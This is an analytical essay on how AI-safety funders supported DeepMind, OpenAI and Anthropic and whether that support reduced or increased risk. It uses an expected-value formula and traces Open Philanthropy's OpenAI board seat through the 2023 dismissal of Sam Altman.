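# What early support for AI labs teaches about today's AI safety bets

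## What the safety community gave the first AI labs

Between about 2010 and 2022, people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe gave money, staff and public approval to three young organisations trying to build it: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these supporters hoped the technology would be safer if its makers shared their fears. All three organisations are now among the world's leading AI developers, and the people who helped them still disagree about whether the help reduced the danger or increased it. The disagreement matters to funders and researchers with the same worries, who are now deciding whether to support a new set of companies and projects.

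The safety community is a loose network of funders, researchers and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype, is a good example of how they connect. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn was a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He also gave money to MIRI and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Kahn, 2020, *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*).

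The other relevant fortune belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A New York Times report reposted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, describes Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. Much of the couple's giving went through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Training them takes so much computing power that a lab needs outside money long before it has much to sell. The first labs' need for funding gave the safety community a chance to get involved.

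### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Jaan Tallinn's investment fund bought shares in the second and third funding rounds and ended with about 1 per cent of the company, and Tallinn sat on the board. He has put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". When an investor who worries about safety takes part of a funding round, less of it is left for investors who don't.

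In 2012 Hassabis visited Elon Musk's rocket factory, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation on Earth collapsed. Hassabis suggested that AI might also cause such a collapse. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor the company, according to Walter Isaacson's *The control key* (2023). A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google.

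Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Musk had tried to prevent the sale, and warned Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry" (Fortune, 2023). Reported prices range from about $400 million to about $600 million.

Neither man had much voting power. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports from DeepMind's official filing that Musk had 505,051 of roughly 16.4 million shares, or about 3 per cent, worth between $12 million and $18 million at the reported prices. The venture fund of Peter Thiel, whom Hassabis called DeepMind's first major investor, had over a quarter of the shares, more than any single founder. The founders kept a majority on the board throughout.

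### OpenAI

Musk also co-founded OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation that its backers saw as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant, paid as $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares for the grant, but wanted a partnership in exchange, with a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. OpenAI had other large sources of income at the time.

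Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, but put no money in. Some lists of OpenAI's early funders, including Kahn's, name him, but the later interview with Semafor contradicts them.

### Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI with a group of colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they started Anthropic in early 2021. People familiar with the split told Semafor that the founders thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. Accounts differ on who first raised the subject of funding. According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard of the plan, but according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors and turned to Tallinn among others.

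Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, a $124 million investment led by Tallinn, on 28 May of that year. The other investors it named were Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Moskovitz also became a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which many accounts mistakenly include in this group, invested in the second round, about a year later, when Anthropic already had a staff of around 40. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, led that $580 million round. FTX supplied about $500 million of it, four times the total of the first round, and received non-voting shares.

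FTX is easily mistaken for a founding investor in Anthropic, since lists of "safety money" tend to group all of the company's investors together, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* dates the FTX purchase to 2021. The mistake distorts any judgement of the early support, because it makes the founding money look five times larger than it was and ties the company's start to FTX's founder, whose exchange later went bankrupt. In March 2024 the bankrupt estate arranged to sell two-thirds of the holding to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block. The largest buyer was an investment company from Abu Dhabi.

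| Date | Lab | Supporter | Amount | Return the supporter expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2014 sale | DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn | About 1% of the shares | Shares; worried money in place of indifferent money |
| 2012 | DeepMind | Elon Musk | $5 million | Shares; a way to monitor the company |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | No financial return; a partnership and a board seat |
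| May 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz and others | $124 million for the whole round | Shares; a lab that put safety first |
| About a year later | Anthropic | FTX | About $500 million of a $580 million round | Shares without votes |

### Support other than money

Money is the easiest part of the safety community's help to count, but it may have been the smaller part. In the forum post *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023), a critic of the labs, lists the other kinds of help.

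The safety community helped the first AI labs partly through introductions. Hassabis and Legg pitched DeepMind to Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran. Musk attended a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Tallinn first met Amodei through MIRI. Tallinn later chose not to take a board seat at Anthropic and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. In this small circle, business and private life overlapped. In its notice of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

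The safety community also supplied the labs with recruits. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers, recommended jobs at the labs. Scholars from the Future of Humanity Institute took positions at DeepMind. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied to Remmelt's post, thought that such recruits' work had mattered far more at OpenAI than the $30 million grant. He added that many of them would have gone there without it.

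The safety community also gave the labs approval. A company that trains powerful models while warning of their dangers has a credibility problem, and a public partnership with people known for worrying about those dangers reduces it. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued within weeks of the grant that approval was the main thing OpenAI had received. He reasoned that the sum was too small to mean much to OpenAI, so the organisation must have been getting something else. By his count the grant was still larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together, which made it a strong sign to onlookers of where the funder placed its hopes. Approval can also benefit the funder, and Open Philanthropy listed greater legitimacy for safety work among the benefits it expected. Both effects are very hard to measure.

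### Counterfactuals, externalities and sign uncertainty

The dispute over this support involves a few terms from economics and philosophy that a household example can explain. Suppose a parent hears that some teenagers are planning a party with alcohol and offers the family living room so that an adult will be in the house. The supervision may prevent an accident. But the offer may also turn a vague plan into a real party and attract guests whose parents would not have let them go without an adult there.

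The counterfactual is what would have happened without the offer, which might be the same party in an empty house, a smaller party, or no party. The parent has to judge the offer against the counterfactual but can never observe it. An externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision, such as neighbours kept awake at two in the morning. The parent also faces sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. This is worse than not knowing how much good it does. A parent who doubted only the size of the benefit could still make the offer, since it takes little effort, but one who doubts the sign may do better not to offer the living room.

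Tallinn expressed the same doubt about Anthropic to Semafor. He said it was "great to have this safety-focused thing" and that it was also "proliferation", since one more competitor might make everyone go faster. The most important externality in these cases is that help given for another purpose may speed up AI development. If this is harmful, the harm falls on people who never invested. The size of the speedup depends partly on whether other investors would have supplied the money anyway, and Tallinn believes they would have.

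People who know the field well can disagree about whether a grant did more good than harm. In the replies to Remmelt, Greenblatt called the OpenAI grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made. Nick Laing, another commenter, thought that even a tiny contribution to a race between AI companies could make the grant strongly harmful on balance, but he said he was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

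### The labs at the end of 2026, and the new bets

Google still owns DeepMind, and Hassabis still runs it. Google and Hassabis each own part of Anthropic, as Sherwood News reported in 2026, so the three labs are less separate than their rivalry suggests.

OpenAI has grown from a non-profit into a business that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has since put off its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the target it set in September.

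Anthropic went public first, listing on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic had already raised $141 billion from investors before then, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The round that Tallinn led was less than a thousandth of that $141 billion, though the first money a company receives may help it in ways that later money cannot.

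Tallinn's early investment made him a billionaire. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down.

The safety community now faces a similar decision in three places. Investors can back start-ups that sell AI safety products, such as tools for testing or monitoring models, often to the frontier labs. Outside assessors can work inside the labs, with access to internal systems and staff, under terms that the labs help write. And funders and researchers can support new labs that promise to put safety first, such as Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024. Anthropic raised its first $124 million on a similar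 promise.

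## How the balance of help and harm can change sign

Support for an AI lab can buy influence over it and can also speed up AI. A short formula sets one effect against the other:

net effect = qB − ac

Here q is the chance that the influence works, and B is the risk it removes if it does. The second half is the acceleration externality, where a is the number of months by which the support brings AI forward and c is the risk each lost month adds. B and c are measured in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe. A positive result means the support made the world safer.

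To apply the formula to an invented example, suppose a funder buys a stake in a young lab to gain influence over it. If the influence works, the lab takes precautions that cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 18 per cent, so B is 2 percentage points. The funder puts the chance of this at one in five. It also expects its money to bring AI forward by one month, and guesses that losing a month of preparation adds 0.2 points of risk. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points and the expected harm is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, for a net reduction in risk of 0.2 points.

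A colleague thinks the influence in the same deal has only a one-in-ten chance of working and that the speed-up will be two months. The benefit is then 0.2 points and the harm is 0.4, a net loss of 0.2 points. The two people agree about B and c, and their different estimates of the chance of influence and the length of the speed-up are both reasonable.

| Invented case | q | B | a | c | Benefit (qB) | Harm (ac) | Net effect |
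|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's estimate | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Influence half as likely | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Speed-up twice as long | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The support breaks even when q = ac/B. For the support to do more good than harm, the influence must have a better than one-in-ten chance of working if the speed-up is one month, and better than one in five if it is two months. In this example, one estimate that is off by a factor of two wipes out the gain, and two such errors in the same direction turn it into a loss.

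Suppose the true value of each of the four inputs could be either half or double the funder's estimate, which gives 16 combinations. The support does harm in 5 of them, and the net effect ranges from −0.7 to about +1.6 points. If all 16 are equally likely, the average effect is about +0.3 points, but there is still almost a one-in-three chance of doing harm.

Real disagreements are much wider than a factor of two. *Quotes* (DiGiovanni, 2025), a collection of remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, includes an interview in which the podcaster Rob Wiblin observes that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. That gap needn't affect the sign, because someone who thinks the danger is 500 times smaller will probably reduce B and c by the same factor, and the break-even chance depends only on their ratio.

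The gap does matter when support reduces one danger and increases another. In the same interview, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says that fewer AI companies would be easier to coordinate and regulate, but would leave an extremely powerful technology in very few hands. Someone who fears tyranny more than AI escaping human control could therefore give B a negative value.

The two halves of the formula can also be linked. DiGiovanni quotes Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, who thinks company leaders will hold back a system while they can see an unsolved safety problem in it. If Dai is right, solving the problems leaders easily understand brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they don't notice. Some support would then speed up AI because the safety work succeeded.

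### What to count

Anyone using the formula must decide how far to trace the effects of a gift. This question came up in March 2026 in the comments on Asya Bergal's forum post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that funds "capacity-building", which means finding and training people to work on catastrophic risks. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

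One commenter thought that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of capacity-building. The commenter said that anyone who counts the labs as a harm would probably conclude that capacity-building has done far more harm than good so far, but wasn't sure that the labs should be counted that way.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this verdict plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same movement produced a group of people with a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons, and others now turn to that group to understand what is happening. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from the labs' acceleration.

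His point is that harms and benefits should be counted over the same scope. A narrow account of the 2017 OpenAI grant would include $30 million, a board seat and whatever followed from them. A wide account would include OpenAI's existence, and therefore also the safety research done there and the public attention its products brought to the subject. Both are defensible, but it is inconsistent for a critic to blame the grant for the whole AI race while crediting it with one board seat, or for a defender to credit it with all of OpenAI's safety research while blaming it only for the few weeks by which $30 million might have sped up the race.

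A wide account also has to subtract what would have happened anyway from both the help and the harm. Another reply in the thread did this for the movement as a whole. Its writer doubted that people in a slower world would have used the extra time well, and expected that without the movement they would have met the same dangers more blindly. The first point implies that c in the formula is small, because losing a month does little harm if nobody was going to do much with it. This is hard to check because what people do with a month depends partly on how many of them are already worried, and the movement changed that number.

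Someone at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, estimated that one new safety researcher of typical ability probably makes up for the harm done by about 100 new researchers who work on making AI more capable, though 10 could also be plausible. MATS has eight graduates in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job, so it is well above break-even on either estimate.

That sum depends on the job labels being right. Another commenter worried that some of what passes for safety research mostly helps companies build more powerful systems. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, goes further in *What just happened?* (2026). He now thinks that no widely used definition of "alignment research", the study of how to make AI do what people intend, picks out work that is reliably good for the world. If he is even half right, the number of people in safety jobs is weak evidence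 of whether the help outweighs the harm.

Habryka sorts good projects from bad ones without the labels, by asking what people will be rewarded for once they are in place. He considers a project bad if it puts people where they are rewarded for building stronger AI or gaining personal power, and good if it puts them where they are mainly rewarded for helping others understand the situation accurately. He called this only his best short summary and expected many exceptions in both groups.

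A funder can apply such a test on the day of the grant, when incentives are visible but results are years away. By this test, most recruitment into the first labs looks bad, and paying independent researchers to explain the risks looks good. The test is harder to apply to a safety researcher who is paid by a lab but whose reputation depends on accuracy, or to an outside group that needs a lab's goodwill to get access. Habryka said he would happily register predictions about whole classes of projects. Until somebody scores such predictions, his test is an experienced person's judgement about incentives and provides no numbers for the formula.

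### One lab and one more employee

An employee can do good at a lab that does harm overall. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, considers this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He treats a new employee as, to a first approximation, amplifying the institution's existing effect, whether good or bad. An employee of a harmful institution should therefore expect to add to the harm. But the employee's own project can do good, and sometimes that good outweighs the harm they add.

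Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. A new employee makes the lab one-thousandth more effective, which adds 0.001 points. The same employee finds a serious flaw in the lab's safety tests, and the repair removes 0.003 points. The employee has lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.002 points overall, even though the lab is harmful. Similarly, somebody who joins a beneficial lab may do harm by working on the one project that speeds up the race.

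An investment's effect is less likely than a person's to differ from the lab's. A shareholder's money goes into the general budget and pays for everything the lab does, so it usually does good if the lab does good overall and harm if the lab does harm. An investment can be an exception if the investor gets a real say in decisions or takes the place of a worse investor. Jaan Tallinn hoped to do the latter at DeepMind.

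Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation. He thinks an AI company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as testing safety methods on the most advanced models and giving credible warnings, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He expects these benefits to outweigh the harm from the company's part in the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in the extinction or disempowerment of humanity. He says that whether the company as a whole does good is "not a decisive crux" for his decision, since the effect of his own work could have a different sign.

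One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for turning the job down. The reader also complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious option, working against the companies, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. This is a fair objection to any argument that compares a job only with doing nothing, because a talented person's alternative is the next best job. Carlsmith says that much of his doubt is about that alternative, but he keeps the details private.

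Ngo objects to the whole style of reasoning about one's own small effect. He compares it to planning to put money into a stock market bubble and sell before the crash. Each investor's plan may make sense on its own, but many investors are making the same plan, and together they inflate the bubble. He advises people to choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group.

Suppose a thousand people each calculate that joining the invented lab would make the world 0.002 points safer, and all of them join. Their general contribution to the lab adds 1 point of risk. Their separate safety projects should remove 3 points, but a thousand projects in one company overlap, so suppose they remove only half a point. The group has then raised the risk by half a point, although each member's calculation would have been right for the first person to join.

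In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, imagines everyone who shares his fears leaving the AI companies. He expects progress would slow only slightly, because other people would take over the investment and much of the talent, and he thinks the world would be worse off on balance. Carlsmith likewise doubts that restraint by worried people would influence rivals who plan to charge ahead regardless.

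Karnofsky was describing 2025, and the answer may have been different earlier. According to Ngo, people who described themselves as working on safety led much of the effort to build larger language models at OpenAI, and one of them then persuaded DeepMind to follow. If a few dozen people were responsible for much of that effort in 2019, their absence would have mattered more then than the absence of thousands would matter now. Whether joining or funding a lab does more good than harm can therefore change as the rest of the field grows, even if the lab stays the same.

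### Three responses to not knowing the sign

Karnofsky accepts the uncertainty and acts anyway. He says even research into detecting deceptive AI, which looks harmless, could backfire by drawing people away from another method that would have worked or by making companies feel safe too early. His interviewer, Wiblin, suggested that some safety projects had reached 60/40 odds of helping rather than harming over the next few decades. Karnofsky accepted this as reasonable for modest aims, but for effects on the whole long-run future he thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", barely above even. He still calls AI safety a great cause to work on because the stakes are so high.

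If a bet has a 51 per cent chance of helping and a 49 per cent chance of doing an equal amount of harm, the expected gain is 2 per cent of what is at stake. That may be a lot if the stake is humanity's future. But the gain disappears if the harms are on average just over 4 per cent larger than the benefits, whereas at 60/40 they would have to be 50 per cent larger. Knowing the odds alone gives us no reason to think that the benefits and harms are so close in size.

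Karnofsky also believes that people overestimate how reliably good their own projects are, and that the odds of a project doing good come closer to even as people learn about more considerations. It isn't clear why this correction should leave the odds just above 50 per cent rather than just below. He also has a personal interest in the answer, because he and his wife, Anthropic's president, have a large financial stake in the company.

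Wiblin countered that doubling the number of people doing every kind of safety work would surely have more than a 51 per cent chance of improving the outcome. Karnofsky agreed, because noise shrinks as the sample grows. He is right if the projects are independent of one another. With 10,000 projects of equal size, each with a 51 per cent chance of helping, the chance that the total is positive is about 98 per cent. With three projects, it is 51.5 per cent. A funder choosing among three labs therefore gets almost none of the benefit of averaging that makes the whole field look like a good bet.

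DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can justify the figure of 51. He lists Karnofsky's backfire effects and others, and does not think people can weigh them against the benefits precisely enough to judge a project positive or negative in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". Even a project with none of the listed backfire effects may have good or bad effects that nobody has discovered yet.

The 16 combinations above show what he means. Their average was +0.3 only because each got the same weight, which the evidence did not require. A more pessimistic person could give most of the weight to the 5 harmful ones and get a negative average from the same facts. If the evidence allows both sets of weights, choosing one is arbitrary. It would be more honest to keep the whole range of averages and, where that range includes both gains and losses, to conclude that the project is neither better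 nor worse than doing nothing.

This view goes back to the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who in 2016 distinguished two ways of being clueless about the results of an action. Helping a stranger across the road will change who meets whom for centuries, and may cause or prevent the birth of a tyrant. But we have no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from walking on, so the unknown effects cancel out and we can decide based on the visible benefit. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Early support for a lab fits that description well, since we have reason to expect good from influence over the lab and harm from a faster race.

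DiGiovanni's view is hard to refute, but it gives a funder no reason either to support a lab or to refuse, so the funder must decide on other grounds, such as nearer effects or ordinary honesty. Someone also has to judge where a range ends, for example that q might be as low as 0.05 but not 0.005, and that choice is arbitrary too, though less so.

Sometimes the range doesn't cross zero. If a project almost certainly speeds up AI by less than a day, then the harm, ac, is tiny, and even a pessimistic guess at q leaves a gain. On this view, finding projects that could do only a little harm is more useful than arguing about the exact size of a large benefit.

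A third response is that trying to plan must be better than not planning, even if the plans are sometimes wrong. Wiblin's question about doubling all safety work relies on this idea: people have at least some ability to tell helpful work from harmful work, so more effort should help on average.

This reply seems right for thinking and for research with few side effects, and it is a good answer to general despair about knowing anything. It works less well for founding or funding a lab, because studying the chart doesn't make the ship leave sooner, but money for a lab may. The reply is strongest when a is close to zero, and the argument about the early labs is mostly about whether it was.

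### What a few unfinished cases can show

The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't reveal which side was right, because good decisions often have bad results. In the first example, the funder's deal was worth +0.2 points on average, but the influence had only a one-in-five chance of working. Four times out of five, the funder would end up with the speed-up and no influence, a loss of 0.2 points. The average is positive because the fifth case brings a gain of 1.8. Looking back on the real loss in the other four cases, most people would call the decision a mistake, even though it was good on average.

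Nobody can observe the result directly either. If no catastrophe has happened so far, people can't see whether the chance of one has fallen from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. They can observe whether the influence changed particular decisions, but three cases are little evidence of how often it does. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such influence works 20 per cent of the time and that it works 10 per cent of the time. After seeing it fail in three cases out of three, they should still give the 20 per cent hypothesis a 41 per cent chance. It would take 26 failures in a row to make the odds against that hypothesis 20 to 1. The two rates differ by a factor of two, which can be enough to change the balance from help to harm.

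These sums assume the cases are independent, but the labs were closely connected. OpenAI's backers wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several of the same supporters were involved in more than one case. Counting FTX's later investment in Anthropic as a fourth case adds an investor but no new lab. If the supporters made one mistake about how companies behave under competition, they may have made it three times, and the three cases would then repeat one lesson rather than independently confirm it.

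In *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo warns that people now trust Anthropic too much, as they once did OpenAI. The companies' shared history makes the comparison relevant, but it doesn't mean Anthropic will behave like OpenAI, since many of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with how it was run.

Hindsight also distorts these cases, because OpenAI's size today makes the race seem like something a funder in 2017 should have foreseen. Ngo remembers a 2019 talk at DeepMind in which Jan Leike, a safety researcher, argued that human-level AI might be about six years away. As far as Ngo can tell, almost nobody else there was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of the founders. If most of DeepMind's own staff weren't expecting progress that fast, an outside funder two years earlier could be excused for not expecting it either.

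A history of early support for AI labs will tend to leave out harmless failures and people who decided not to speed up AI progress. People study the large labs because they grew so large, and they rarely consider support for labs that came to nothing. Restraint is even harder to see. One commenter on Ngo's post described a small research group that discussed several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and published none of them. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

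Ngo doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reason reliably on that scale. He instead criticizes people for achieving the opposite of what they said they wanted, and their colleagues for not holding them to account. He would like people who make such decisions to write down the beliefs their choice depends on, and to say publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

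Even a few cases can be useful, because one grant can involve a dozen predictions, such as that the lab will publish its safety research, that a board member will see important decisions in advance, or that other investors would have funded the lab anyway. Each can prove right or wrong within a few years, long before anyone knows the long-term effects of AI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy published the benefits it expected from its OpenAI grant, so readers can compare its reasons with what happened.

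## Discounting the value of influence: the OpenAI board seat

Open Philanthropy expected its 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI to do some good as general support for the lab, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". In the formula qB − ac, it was betting on q, the chance that influence works.

People with access to a lab often fail to change what it does, so a careful funder reduces the expected benefit of access by an "influence discount". It is hard to decide how large that discount should be. The OpenAI board seat is unusually well documented because several of the people involved testified under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, came to trial.

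### The terms of the partnership

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He meant to argue for alignment research wherever there was promising work, for close study of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research.

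Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast looks good nine years later. Open Philanthropy also said it would invest a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, so a low q alone would not have surprised it.

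Some of the benefits Open Philanthropy listed didn't depend on changing OpenAI's decisions. Open Philanthropy hoped to understand AI research better, get to know leading researchers and make safety work a more respectable career. A funder can gain these things even if it loses every argument at board meetings, so most of the discount doesn't apply to them, though a funder might also gain them without a board seat.

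Besides Karnofsky's ties to the Amodei family, the grant announcement disclosed that Paul Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that he and Dario Amodei, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind. The advisers were right about the importance of both labs. But friendship can distort an estimate of influence in particular, since a person who gets a friendly hearing every week may mistake it for agreement.

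Ben Hoffman complained in 2017 that OpenAI had sold the seat for too little money to have wanted the money, and so must have wanted approval. One reader objected that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, and that $30 million in hand might matter a good deal. Hoffman replied that if the grant was large for OpenAI, it enlarged a lab he believed was making AI more dangerous, and if it was small, what OpenAI really got was the endorsement. If OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him to talk.

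Another reader suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky the seat for free, and charged for it only to have an easy way to refuse other organisations. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true and saw no conflict with his own account. Years later, a forum commenter who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky described the deal similarly. The commenter wrote that young companies often offer seats to their main backers, and that Altman had been happy for Karnofsky to join but didn't mind if he preferred not to.

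If that is right, the low price is not evidence of a hidden payment, and the money may not have bought the influence. A funder who could have had the seat for free should attribute whatever Karnofsky achieved to his willingness to serve, and any speeding up of AI to the $30 million.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the endorsement was worth. One of Hoffman's readers could not think of anybody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman worried that newcomers a year later would see the main funder of AI safety paying OpenAI and assume there was a consensus. Nobody seems to have measured the endorsement's effect. Either way, the timing is bad for the funder, because a lab receives the endorsement on the day of the announcement and the funder has to wait years to find out whether it got any influence.

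### Karnofsky's years on the board

Very little is public about what Karnofsky did with the seat. The commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky wrote that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any one director has changed. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept secret. Karnofsky later told an interviewer that the grant had let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions at OpenAI. He did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable.

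Directors can rarely give critics the public proof they want, because boards meet in private and a director who publicised each concession would soon stop getting any. The public evidence may therefore understate what the seat achieved. But failed arguments stay private too, so an outsider can't tell from secrecy alone whether to raise or lower the estimate.

A report of secret benefits is still weak evidence that there were any. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a board seat changed something important. Insiders might report good effects 90 per cent of the time if there were some, and 60 per cent of the time if there were none, because people tend to think well of their own efforts. Such a report should then raise the funder's estimate to 27 per cent. Open Philanthropy had planned yearly reviews of whether the partnership was making concrete differences, and even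 a short public summary of one would have been stronger evidence than such a report.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. According to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*, he invited Toner to take his place. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September.

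As far as outsiders could tell, the grant gave Open Philanthropy no lasting right to a board seat, and the sitting directors chose new members. The seat still passed to a like-minded person and lasted beyond the three years of payments, which is better than a pessimist might have predicted in 2017.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By autumn 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Toner, Adam D'Angelo and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

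McCauley, who had joined in 2018, testified that she was at first "cautiously optimistic" about the non-profit board's ability to resist pressure from investors. But the arrangement depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

The clearest example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). The legal newspaper Daily Journal reported the same testimony. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, said the entire board had expressed extreme concern about the launch. Zilis was hardly neutral, since she has four children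 with Musk and his lawyers called her as a witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

Toner had made a more serious accusation in a podcast interview in May 2024, which Hetzner (2024) describes as her first extensive remarks on the affair. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* quotes her as saying it was "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the processes were working. If so, the directors' votes gave them very little influence over safety, however many votes they had.

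The information that reached the directors came unofficially, from inside the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots and complaints about Altman's management, which he put into a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. RTÉ reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence. He said in a sworn deposition that he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and that he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear.

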